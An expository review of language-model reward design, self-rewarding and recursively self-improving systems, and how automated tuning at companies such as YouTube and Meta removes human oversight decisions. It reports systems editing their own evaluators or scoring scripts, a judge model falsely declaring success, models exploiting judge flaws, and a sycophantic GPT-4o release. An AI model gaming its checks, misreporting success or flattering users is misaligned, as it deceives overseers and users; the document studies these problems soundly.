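Language models made it practical to invent new reward terms automatically. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to write rewards for simulated robots:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed.
2. It writes 16 reward functions as Python programs.
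3. Each function trains its own controller for the robot, and a task score F rates the result. For many tasks, F is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. GPT-4 receives the best function together with a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 variations.

The system ran five rounds of this and started over five times, producing 400 reward functions per task. Across 29 tasks, its rewards beat those written by experts on 83 percent, with an average improvement of 52 percent. The experts' rewards had one advantage, because people had tuned the training settings to suit them. When GPT-4 was given only the task score, without the record of individual terms, the average result on one set of tasks fell by 28.6 percent.

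In one example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target position. GPT-4 changed a number inside the reward's existing rotation term, rewrote the term for the distance between fingers and object, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. *RF-Agent* (2026) uses separate prompts for different degrees of change, one to make the language model adjust the weights in a reward and another to make it add or remove terms.

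More recent systems search better. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model three roles: proposing unusual rewards, making the best one more stable, and combining good ones. It also keeps the five best rewards found so far. Eureka builds only on the latest round, so it can lose a better reward from an earlier one. With the same language model, R2E averaged 2.49 on six tasks and Eureka 1.46, on a scale where the experts' rewards score 1. Most of that gap comes from one task, opening a cabinet, where the experts' reward did badly and R2E scored more than eight times as high as it did. Without that task, the averages are about 1.36 and 1.13.

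As with other settings, testing each candidate reward takes a training run. *EvoNav* (2026), which describes a system for robot navigation, calls these runs the bottleneck in the search.

Neither Eureka nor R2E changes the task score. Chang and colleagues use the score only to choose between rewards, so the controller never trains on it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also kept the evaluation fixed in *Hyperagents*, where they used robot rewards as one test of agents that modify themselves. All these systems judge the reward program directly by a score that people wrote.

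### Programs that write the measure

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, object that Eureka still needs someone to define good performance, which can be as hard as writing the reward. Their system, LEARN-Opt, receives a written description of the robot, such as a simulated four-legged "ant", and a sentence stating the goal, such as "Make the ant run forward as fast as possible". A language model works out what good behaviour looks like, proposes a way to measure it, and writes a program that ranks the candidate rewards by that measure. The system builds three of these programs, which vote on the best reward in each round.

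They ran each system ten times per task, and then measured the results with metrics they had written themselves. These are the ant's average forward speeds, tested on training runs that the search had not used:

| Reward | Best of ten | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 7.82 | 5.55 |
| LEARN-Opt, own metrics | 8.07 | 5.30 |
| LEARN-Opt, human metrics | 7.49 | 7.01 |

The simulator's original reward reached 7.04. The best of LEARN-Opt's ten rewards beat it, but the average one was clearly worse, and Eureka's rewards showed the same pattern. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users should run the system several times and take the best result. But picking the best result requires a metric, and these tests used the human one. When the human metric also guided the search, the average rose almost to the original reward's level.

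People's judgements also shaped LEARN-Opt's voting procedure. To decide how many analysers to use, Cardenoso and Caarls checked how often the vote agreed with their own metrics on 150 sets of results. Agreement improved up to three analysers and fell when each analyser used more than one metric. LEARN-Opt writes its own measure, but it starts from a goal that a person described, and its voting procedure was tuned to match human choices.

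*WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) also removes the stated goal and gives the system no task description or success score. A model that can read images and text writes ten reward programs, given only what the agent can observe and do. After some training, a judge model compares recordings of the agents in pairs and picks the better agent in each pair. The winners of this tournament guide the next rewards, and the system stops when it judges that an agent has completed the task.

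In one of their games, the agent has to take a key, unlock a second room, find an artefact and use it to defeat a guardian. Opening a decoy chest near the start ends the game. On recordings from this game, the judge picked the agent with the higher success rate in 169 of 180 comparisons. The researchers also checked all eleven of the system's decisions to stop. Ten passed, meaning that at least four fifths of the training runs with the final reward completed the task at least half the time.

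The judge was much less reliable without the tournament. One version of the system revised each reward in isolation, and another had the judge rate all the agents at once. Both stopped early and reported success although no agent had solved the game.

Of these systems, the one by Triantafyllidis and colleagues comes closest to an automated final measure, since no person stated the goal that its judge applied. But the judge was a model trained on human text and pictures, so it had already learned what players usually do with keys, locked doors and treasure chests. Triantafyllidis and colleagues describe the task knowledge in their system as "minimal" rather than zero, and note that the same behaviour can fit several goals. They could check the judge only because their games had a hidden success score.

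### Rewards from AI judgements

Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so chatbot developers began with human comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, which led developers to try AI judges.

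In 2022, Anthropic published a method called constitutional AI. People write a list of principles, an AI model decides which of two answers fits them better, and a reward model learns from these decisions. In the original version, the AI model compared answers for harmlessness, while people still compared them for helpfulness.

The judge can also be the model in training. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of AI evaluation, describes several such systems and warns that when one model both writes and rewards answers, it is harder to ensure that the rewards are accurate. In a well-known example, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues started with Llama 2, an open Meta model with 70 billion weights. They argued that a reward model trained on human choices may be limited by human ability, and that it cannot improve because developers freeze it before using it.

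Yuan and colleagues first trained their model on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each one three times on a five-point scale. Training on the best and worst answers to each prompt made the model more likely to produce the best one and less likely to produce the worst. The updated model then repeated the process. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, and preferred the trained model's answers 9.9 percent of the time after the first stage, 15.4 percent after the second and 20.4 percent after the third. The model also got better at scoring answers. It did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and the researchers expected the gains to level off.

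People set several parts of this process, although it seems circular. They wrote the starting answers and the scoring instructions. An early version of the model wrote the scoring examples, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings.

That system trained the model to judge only in the first stage. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a judge that stops improving limits the quality of the feedback and makes the model more likely to exploit the judge's flaws. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) addresses this by having the model also compare its own judgements and learn from the better ones. The method improved Llama 3, a later and smaller model from Meta, without new human feedback, and brought its judgements closer to people's. But the researchers had to add a rule about length because the answers otherwise kept getting longer.

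*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler loop that doesn't use a scoring prompt. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. If the model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.2, training widens the gap, whether or not the first answer is correct. People don't judge any answers in this loop, but they influence it through the choice of reward and through the text and earlier training that produced the starting probabilities.

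### Is a human measure at the top enough?

Following each chain upwards leads to something that people set, but what they set varies a great deal:

| Method | What judges a change | What people set |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned discount | Return at a reference discount | The reference discount and the games' points |
| Eureka and R2E | Task score | The task score |
| LEARN-Opt | Metrics written by a language model | A sentence stating the goal and a description of the robot |
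| WATERFALL | AI judge watching recordings | The games and the system's instructions |
| Constitutional AI | AI judge | Written principles |
| Self-rewarding | The model in training | Starting answers and scoring instructions |

A natural reply to worries about automated rewards is that if humans set the task score at the top and it is right, the rewards below it can look strange without causing harm. The optimal reward problem works this way, since the penalty for thirst was useful because it led to more eating. Ma and colleagues found something similar in Eureka, where most of the rewards had little in common with the experts' rewards and a few conflicted with them, yet did better on the task score.

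This reply holds only if the score covers everything people care about. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a task score may not match human intent, and ran a test that shows the difference. Instead of automatic feedback, GPT-4 received a person's description of how a simulated humanoid should run, and revised the reward to match. The resulting humanoid ran a little slower than the one trained with Eureka's best reward, but its gait was steadier and safer. When 20 people unfamiliar with the project watched videos of both, a large majority preferred the slower one. *Reward Function Design*, a forum post on AI alignment, uses the term "outer misalignment" for a reward that encourages behaviour the programmer did not want. The score used to select rewards can have the same fault, which then affects every reward the tuner selects.

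A further weakness of a measure written in words is that its scores depend on who or what applies it. The scoring instructions in the self-rewarding experiment stayed the same, but the model that read them changed at every stage, so a score of four at the end need not mean what it meant at the start. Yuan and colleagues could tell that the judging had improved because they had set aside 541 examples with human rankings that the model never trained on. For robots, Luo and colleagues point out that even an automatic check on whether the robot has grasped an object can miss what its sensors don't detect, and that training can then reinforce the faulty movement.

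A person writes the task score before the search begins, but that doesn't amount to overseeing the search, because Eureka can try 400 rewards without waiting for anyone. The version with human feedback waits after each attempt, so a person can watch the robot run and object to something the task score doesn't measure.

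## When a tuner improves its own successor

A tuning process can be recursive only if the system it improves goes on to do some of the improving. In Eureka, GPT-4 wrote reward functions that improved from round to round, but GPT-4 itself stayed the same. With the self-rewarding language model, each new version judged the answers used to train the next one.

### Four cases

| Case | What improves | What does the improving | Example |
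|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tuner | A model | A tuner that never changes | TPE choosing a learning rate |
| Tuned tuner | A tuner | A separate process that never changes | The search that discovered DiscoRL's learning rule |
| Promoted tuner | A tuner | The latest version of that tuner | A coding agent that rewrites its own code |
| Editable acceptance rule | A tuner and the rule for keeping changes | The latest version of that tuner | An agent that also rewrites the tests its changes must pass |

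Recursive self-improvement requires at least that a new tuner is promoted and that it tunes better than the version it replaced. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) use "improver" for whatever proposes, tests and applies the changes. Pu and colleagues allow for a person to approve the changes in a recursive process, so recursion alone doesn't remove a human checkpoint.

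In ordinary automated machine learning (AutoML), the tuner stays the same however long it runs. TPE's 300th proposal is usually better than its first only because TPE has more results to work from by then.

A learned optimiser is harder to classify. If a hand-designed formula updates its weights during training, it is a tuned tuner. If engineers instead let the optimiser update its own weights, and swapped in each better version as it appeared, they would be promoting it. Whether this process sped up would depend on whether skill at training, say, image classifiers carries over to training optimisers. Early learned optimisers often failed on networks unlike those they were trained on.

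A model can also speed up the training of its successor. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses the company's Gemini language models to propose changes to programs. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, note that AlphaEvolve's evaluator is fixed. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had sped up part of the code that trains Gemini. A later Gemini can then take over proposing changes in AlphaEvolve, which creates a feedback loop. But faster training code only produces the same model sooner. The successor becomes a better tuner if the company takes the separate step of spending the saved computing time on making it better at writing programs.

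### Comparing the earlier and later tuner

To find out whether a tuner has improved, researchers can give the earlier and later versions the same starting system, the same amount of computing and a task that neither has worked on. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call this equal-compute test a swap test. Write g(s, T) for the average gain when tuner T works on starting system s with a fixed budget, measured on data that played no part in the search. The later tuner is better at s if:

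g(s, later tuner) > g(s, earlier tuner)

The scores from an ordinary run can't show whether tuners are improving, because each tuner works only on the system that exists when its turn comes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any tuner can raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If the earlier tuner worked on A and the later one on B, the later gain would be eight times as large even though the tuners were equally good. A tuner can also get better while its gains shrink, because the system it works on is already close to the highest possible score.

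Many researchers make an easier comparison by running the whole loop twice, once with a tuner that can change and once with a frozen one. This shows whether letting the tuner change helps over a full run, but it doesn't compare the tuners directly, because they are soon working on different systems.

The fresh task guards against mistaking luck for improvement. Suppose a loop tries 99 changes that make no real difference, and every score contains some random error. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that if the loop keeps each change that sets a new record, it will accept 4.2 changes on average. The recorded score will rise, but an independent test will on average show no gain.

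### Proof or trial

In 2003, Schmidhuber proposed a design that rules out such lucky changes. The Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite leads to higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. Expected utility is the average result, weighted by probability, on a measure that the designers supply. The program may change any part of its code, including the proof search and the rule for accepting rewrites, but it can replace that rule only if the replacement first passes the existing rule.

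Nobody has found a practical way to meet this standard. Proving that a memory would help a coding agent would require an exact mathematical description of the agent's language model and of the jobs it will receive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no feasible version could be built until powerful language-model agents arrived, and later systems required good test results instead of proof.

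Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built an early system of this kind. They began with a short program, the seed improver, which takes a solution to some problem and a way of scoring it. It asks GPT-4 for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is itself a program, it can work on its own code:

next improver = current improver applied to its own code

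An improver's score is the average score of the solutions it produces for a set of practice problems. In the main experiment, each solution had to predict the labels of new ten-bit strings. A hidden subset of the bits determined each string's correct label, but some of the labels given were wrong. With GPT-4, average performance on new examples rose over the first few rounds. One improver wrote itself a search that kept the three best solutions found so far and alternated between refining them and trying something different.

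Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers, from a run of four rounds, and compared it with the seed on five kinds of problem that it had not practised on:

| Problem | Seed improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a list of logical conditions | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Predicting labels with no wrong examples | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Splitting a network to cut as many links as possible | 58.7% | 74.2% |
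| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The improved version won every time from the same initial solutions, which is good evidence that it was better at improving other programs. This result doesn't show that it was also better at improving itself. Zelikman and colleagues give this difference between the two tasks as one reason why performance did not rise steadily in individual runs.

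The result also depended on the language model. When Zelikman and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5, average performance fell over successive rounds, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3 percent. They don't call STOP full recursive self-improvement, because the language model inside it never changes. People also supplied the problems, the scores and the number of rounds.

STOP keeps one improver at a time, so a bad rewrite can spoil every later round. The Darwin Gödel Machine, described in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), avoids this by storing many versions in an archive. It picks an agent from the archive, has it modify its own code, tests the result and adds promising new versions. A version that scores moderately well can still lead to a much better one. On Polyglot, a benchmark in which an agent must make requested changes to a body of code, the agents' score rose from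 14.2 to 30.7 percent over 80 rounds.

The language model, the tests and the rules for choosing agents from the archive stayed fixed. So did a hand-written step that uses the test results to determine what the agent should change next. A follow-up system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, changes how the search chooses which agents to build on. It rates an agent by how well its descendants do, since the highest-scoring agent doesn't always produce the best descendants.

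### When the task is not coding

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that its test and the job of rewriting itself are both coding tasks, so practice at one should help with the other. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with poetry, where an agent that learned to write better poems would not thereby get better at editing its own code.

Their answer, Hyperagents, puts two agents into one program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent, which is the tuner, can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The first meta agent had almost no guidance, just a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. Zhang and colleagues tried the system on two jobs at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing rewards for a simulated four-legged robot. These are median test scores from five runs of 100 rounds:

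| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a frozen meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The original Darwin Gödel Machine failed outside coding, as expected. Hyperagents did significantly better than the frozen version and at least as well as the version people had adapted for these jobs, although the latter difference was not statistically significant. The zeros for paper decisions make the progress look larger than it was. The starting agent failed because it didn't put its answers in the required form, so some of the improvement came from fixing the format.

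The meta agent gave itself a record of past scores and a memory for its conclusions. In one entry, it wrote that version 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two.

To see whether the tuner itself had improved, Zhang and colleagues moved the agents to a new job, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. They carried over the task agent, the meta agent, both or neither, and used the original version of anything they left behind. Each combination had 50 rounds, during which the meta agent could not change:

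| Carried over from earlier runs | Median gain |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Comparing the rows for "neither" and "meta agent only" approximates an equal-compute test, since both had the same number of rounds. Both started with the same task agent, and the later tuner did far better. This is some of the clearest evidence that a tuner has become better at tuning, but the original meta agent was a very weak baseline. It gained 0.01 or less in four of its five runs, and the task agent it was trying to improve again failed on the format of its answers.

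A longer experiment suggests that the head start fades. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, agents from the earlier runs reached 0.640 and agents that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement. The system could not change the evaluator, the data, the language models or the number of rounds. They also fixed the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments, though they report early trials in which the system could edit it.

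### Giving the improved agent the job

A stronger starting point makes the test harder to pass. Weco AI, a company that develops AI research agents, had spent two years building one by hand when it began to automate the work. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe the resulting system, AIDE². It has two loops:

1. A research agent receives some code, a score to improve and a fixed budget in dollars. It tries changes until the money runs out and then picks one solution.
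2. The system grades that solution on hidden data and averages the grades over a set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and agent design.
3. A second agent reads the grades of all the research agents so far and rewrites the code of the best one. If the new version gets a higher grade, the next rewrite starts from it.

The research agent ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the agent rewriting it ran on Claude Opus 4.7. Over eight days without human intervention, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The research agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the hand-built agent's 0.749.

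The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of improvement by itself. Two repeat runs accepted two and four rewrites, which brought the average across the three runs to about the 4.2 expected if no rewrite helped. Better evidence comes from four outside benchmarks that weren't used for selection, on which the final agent matched or beat the hand-built one. One required agents to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem absent from the selection tasks.

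A human engineer might have made several of the changes. The original agent always built on its best solution so far, while the final one switched between five strategies, from cautious edits to aggressive rewrites. The final agent also read a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, and left more of the budget for further attempts. Another change, a rule meant to avoid solutions that had scored well by luck, never altered the agent's choice.

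Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement, but under the stricter definition the eight-day run only tuned a tuner, because the hand-built agent did all the rewriting and none of the seven improved agents replaced it. In a separate experiment, which they call the ignition test, they gave the job of rewriting research agents to the agent produced by the fifth accepted rewrite. That agent and the hand-built agent each ran the loop three times for 50 steps, starting from the same research agent.

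The final grades averaged 0.780 when the new agent did the tuning and 0.782 when the hand-built one did. The new agent's runs neared their final level after about 20 steps, versus about 40 for the hand-built agent's, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs each too few to show that it learned faster. Their result shows how an agent can improve at research tasks without becoming measurably better at improving research agents, though it doesn't rule out that the new agent is a better tuner.

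AIDE² also shows that an acceptance rule can change even when nobody has made it editable. The system always kept the agent with the highest grade, and the agents could not alter that rule. But the scoring script for one task crashed on every test case if a solution failed any one of them. The final agent included a patch that prevented this. The repair was sensible, but it also changed how the system graded that task.

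### What the published comparisons cover

Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined how often researchers test the tuner as well as its products. They searched for papers posted by 17 October 2026 that used the phrase "recursive self-improvement", or something close to it, in the title or abstract. They found 114 studies that had run and evaluated a self-improving loop, 90 of which described their own system as recursive self-improvement:

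| Evidence in the study | Studies |
|---|---|
| Some testing beyond the tasks that guided the loop | 81 of 90 |
| Testing on tasks that played no part in any choice | 54 of 90 |
| Comparison with another method given equal resources | 33 of 90 |
| At least two full runs of the loop, with their results tested | 20 of 90 |
| Equal-compute test, among studies claiming a better improver | 4 of 26 |

Of the other 22 studies that claimed a better improver, three started both versions from the same point but didn't state that the budgets were equal. Seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one, nine made some other comparison and three made none. Chen, Zhu and Zheng conclude that the field has much better evidence about the systems its loops produce than about the loops themselves.

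STOP is one of the four that passed their strict standard, although they describe its results as mixed. In the other three, the later improver did better. One of these is MetaRSI, which Tan and colleagues built. It can change a model's training data, its weights or the software around it, and it also revises how it proposes these changes. When the original and revised improvers each worked on a copy of the same system with equal budgets, the original added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2.

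An AI assistant did most of the audit's first reading, and where a human reader disagreed with it, a third reader nearly always sided with the human. Correcting the assistant's errors makes the field look worse. In the random sample that people checked, 45 percent of the self-described recursive studies tested on tasks that had not been used to make any choice, compared with 60 percent in the full count, and 14 percent tested repeated runs, compared with 22 percent. The audit also records only what researchers reported, and an improver that nobody has tested properly may still be a better one.

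One of Chen, Zhu and Zheng's objections was that the transfer experiment in Hyperagents was not an equal-compute test, because the task agent had moved to the new job together with the meta agent. The version of the Hyperagents paper dated 3 November 2026 answers this with an experiment that moves the meta agent alone, which gained 0.620. Srikanth and colleagues write that a definitive ignition test for AIDE² would be prohibitively expensive, which explains why the evidence is missing but leaves the question open.

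### Answers a machine can check

These loops can run only where thousands of attempts can be scored quickly. Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 recent systems and found that 69 percent improved themselves against a target that a machine can check, such as software tests, an answer key or a number to maximise. The audit found a similar share, with 65 of its 90 studies in areas where answers are verifiable.

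Tan and colleagues also looked for working loops in 22 fields and found 55. They ranked the fields in levels by how hard the work is to check. All but two of the loops were in fields where the check is a test with a definite answer, a simulation or the reproduction of a published result. The other two were in handling objects with robots and classifying legal charges. The total had risen from 22 loops in August 2026, but all 33 additions were in the two levels where work is easiest to check, and eight fields still had no loops.

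Economics, medicine, law, history and philosophy lack an automatic way to tell whether a piece of real work is good. The gaps don't seem to come from a lack of knowledge, since models score about as well on exam-style questions in these subjects as they do in many fields that have loops.

One way around this is to let the system write its own check. In 14 of the 90 studies in the audit, the system could edit its own acceptance rule by changing its evaluator, scoring guide or tests. One of them, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, compares each new evaluator with fixed answers or human labels before using it. Eight of the 14 report no such outside reference, so a rising score in those studies may only reflect a change in how the system is scored.

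## Which human decisions automated tuning removes

People chose the tasks, grading scripts and budget for AIDE², let it run for eight days without intervening, and then read the results. How much oversight people lose in such a loop depends on which decisions they stop making and how well they could make those decisions before.

### What makes a human checkpoint effective

A process can wait for a person's approval without gaining much from it. An engineer with ten seconds to approve a change will approve nearly everything, and so will one who sees only the score that the tuner has just raised. A human checkpoint in a tuning loop is effective when the person has:

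1. enough information about the change and its effects to see what might be wrong;
2. enough time to use that information;
3. the authority to refuse, so that the change does not go ahead if they object;
4. a criterion other than the score being optimised.

These conditions draw on Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), who argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference, which an overseer with a broken stop button lacks. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well. They list time pressure among the things that undermine these conditions, though time is not a separate condition. Someone with a few seconds to react to a warning, for example, cannot find out much about it. They also treat effectiveness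 as a matter of degree, so a check that is good enough for one system may be too weak for another.

The fourth condition in the list matters especially for optimisation. Suppose a tuner raises clicks on a video site by favouring videos with misleading titles. Even a careful, well-meaning engineer will approve the change if they check only whether clicks went up. To catch the problem, they have to check something else, such as whether the titles match the videos.

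Authority can affect how people see their own role. In an oversight study described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker link between their own actions and a drone crash. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues and adds that a motivating, satisfying job could make overseers more likely to want to do it well.

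### Seven decisions in a tuning cycle

Somebody or something has to settle seven questions:

1. Objective: what should tuning improve?
2. Allowed changes: which settings or code may change, and how far?
3. Each trial: what should the tuner try next?
4. Interpretation: why did the score change?
5. Acceptance: should later trials build on this result?
6. Release: should people start using the new model?
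7. Stopping: when should a trial or the whole search end?

A person tuning a model by hand makes all of these decisions. TPE chooses each trial instead, while a code-editing agent like the one in autoresearch also interprets results and decides which changes to keep. This section calls a decision "kept" if a person still makes it, "moved" if a person sets a rule beforehand or checks the outcome later and a program does the rest, and "removed" if no person has any part in it.

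A company can automate the decision to accept a change as the baseline for later candidates without automating the decision to release it to users. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a system that improves recommendations in a gaming-community app run by the Chinese company NetEase. Over several months, it completed 1,586 evaluations of changes to the recommendation models. When a candidate's score on stored data rises by enough in a single run, a program makes it the new baseline without human approval. This happened about 70 times. Engineers choose which candidates to test on users, and an internal review decides which of those to release to everyone. Zhang and colleagues at NetEase warn that some of the gains that led to acceptance may have been luck. A reviewer could reject a bad candidate at release without knowing that the search had used some of its evaluations to build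 on a lucky result.

### The removal argument

The case that automated tuning reduces oversight has four premises:

1. When people tune by hand, someone looks at the results between trials.
2. That look catches faults that the score misses.
3. Automation removes the look.
4. Nothing equivalent replaces it.

People who tune a model by hand do look at it, but often not closely. *MLtuner* (2018) describes practitioners who lower the learning rate by hand when a model's accuracy stops rising. This takes a lot of monitoring, but they only have to monitor the accuracy. Replacing them with a program that follows the same rule therefore removes little oversight.

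Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues interviewed 20 machine-learning experts and surveyed 71 for *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* (2022). Manual tuning was the most common method in the survey. More than 97 percent of respondents tuned settings to improve performance, but 69 percent also did so to understand their model better, and for that purpose they mostly worked by hand. One interviewee tuned manually to get smooth behaviour from a model, which is hard to turn into a score. Another had altered a standard design, didn't know what problems to expect, and wanted to find them quickly. A third said that random search would be enough if finding the best model were the only concern and nobody asked how they got there. The study recorded practitioners' aims, so it can't show how many faults they found.

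A bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, illustrates the second premise. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that the bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. Bing measured its progress by its share of searches and its revenue, so a program that kept whatever raised those numbers would have kept the bug. People who knew what a search engine is for could see that the numbers were misleading, and they recommended judging experiments mainly by how often users came back.

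But a quick look between trials would not have been enough to work this out. Kohavi and colleagues write that each of the paper's five puzzling results, including the Bing bug, took several people weeks or months to analyse properly.

A person can also notice a fault and still fail to stop it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automatic evaluations generally looked good and the users in a small live test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, although none explicitly identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and began to withdraw it three days later. The testers had applied a criterion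 of their own, but they had no authority to block the release. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on such judgements, even when the metrics look good.

Whether automation removes the look, as the third premise says, depends on how a company sets it up. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that improves the models used to rank advertisements. It stops for an engineer after proposing ideas, after planning the experiments, after running them and after writing up a proposal. At each stop the engineer can approve the next stage, ask for changes or end the session. Another Meta system, the Ranking Engineer Agent, stops less often. An engineer confirms its plan and computing budget, and it can then work for days or weeks with periodic oversight (Meta, 2026). *EvoRec* (2026) presents a framework for improving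 recommendation models "without human intervention".

### YouTube's self-evolving recommender

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube, which serves billions of users, where engineers leave nearly all of the middle of the process to agents. Google uses the system to improve the models that rank videos, including on the page where people watch them. A ranking model learns from a reward calculated from viewers' behaviour, but the company judges the model by business metrics, which take days or weeks of live use to measure.

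Two agents, both running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, share a journal that records every configuration they have tried and its results. The offline agent wakes every five minutes to propose changes, start training runs or score the results. It works in three roles, each with its own tools:

- The optimiser role can change the formula that updates the model's weights, along with settings such as the learning rate and batch size.
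- The architecture role can rewrite the structure of the network, including adding components that no engineer has put on a list.
- The reward role can search the logs of viewers' behaviour for patterns and rewrite the formula for the training reward.

Each role focuses on about ten lines of a roughly thousand-line model definition, the amount a human engineer typically changes. The researchers divided the work this way because an agent that had to handle all the code at once began to make things up.

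Once a day, the online agent ranks the candidates in the journal, trains the most promising ones and assigns real viewers to them. It then collects the business metrics and ends the experiments that have dropped out of the top group. Its prompt includes the limits it should respect, such as the instruction in the published example not to let a certain metric rise by more than 1 percent. Wang and colleagues do not describe a separate program that enforces this limit. In AutoLR, by contrast, ordinary code rejects any candidate that harms a protected metric by more than a set amount, however good its main score is, and the language models can't override that rejection.

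The offline agent's most striking change was to the reward. The paper hides the names of the signals, but the old formula had this form:

old reward = (A + B) × C

The agent added a factor D for whether the viewer is actively engaging with content on the site:

new reward = D × (A + B) × C

D equals 1 when a logged quantity is zero, and falls towards a minimum as that quantity grows. If an event earned 8 points under the old formula and D is 0.5, it now earns 4. Losses under different rewards can't be compared, so the agent checks new rewards against a separate measure, such as how well the model predicts which videos people will watch for a long time. The online agent then tests the best candidates on viewers.

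These are the live results for the main part of the site in the study:

| Part changed | Change | YouTube-wide metric | Metric for that part of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Switch from Adagrad to RMSprop, another standard update formula | +0.06% | +0.12% |
| Optimiser | Training four times as fast | −0.01% | +0.06% |
| Optimiser | Training twice as fast again | +0.01% | +0.09% |
| Architecture | Gates that multiply signals by a learned amount | +0.06% | +0.14% |
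| Architecture | A refined version of the gates | −0.02% | +0.12% |
| Reward | The new factor D | +0.05% | +0.17% |
| Reward | New values for four numbers in the reward | +0.05% | +0.21% |

Four of the seven changes clearly improved the YouTube-wide metric, and six improved the local one. The gains are small, as are those from human work on a mature system. The average gain from the agents' changes was larger than the gains from 64 percent of the previous six months' manual launches on the YouTube-wide metric and 73 percent on the local one. This comparison covers only changes that reached launch, so it doesn't show how often either method failed. On another part of the site, the agents' redesign of the network raised the local metric by 1.10 percent.

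For the last row of the table, engineers had spent several months looking for values that improved both metrics and had not found any. The agents found some in two weeks, using only live tests and no offline score.

The system's agents also run about a hundred experiments a week without taking any of an engineer's time. Wang and colleagues put the manual workflow at roughly one to ten experiments a week, each taking an engineer roughly one to ten hours. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months, not counting the computing needed to train and test the ranking models.

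Engineers have two steps left. They give the offline agent an initial research idea, and at the end they review the metrics that the online agent has collected. The seven decisions now look like this, with two of them split because people and agents divide the work:

| Decision | Who makes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Objective: business metrics | Engineers rank them by importance | Kept |
| Objective: training reward | The offline agent writes it to serve those metrics | Moved |
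| Allowed changes | Engineers define the roles and supply the research idea | Kept |
| Each trial: offline | The offline agent | Removed |
| Each trial: on viewers | The online agent, under limits in its prompt | Moved |
| Interpretation | The agents during the search, engineers at the end | Moved |
| Acceptance | The agents choose which results to build on | Removed |
| Release | Engineers review the metrics, but the paper doesn't say who approves a launch | Probably kept |
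| Stopping a live test | The online agent | Removed |

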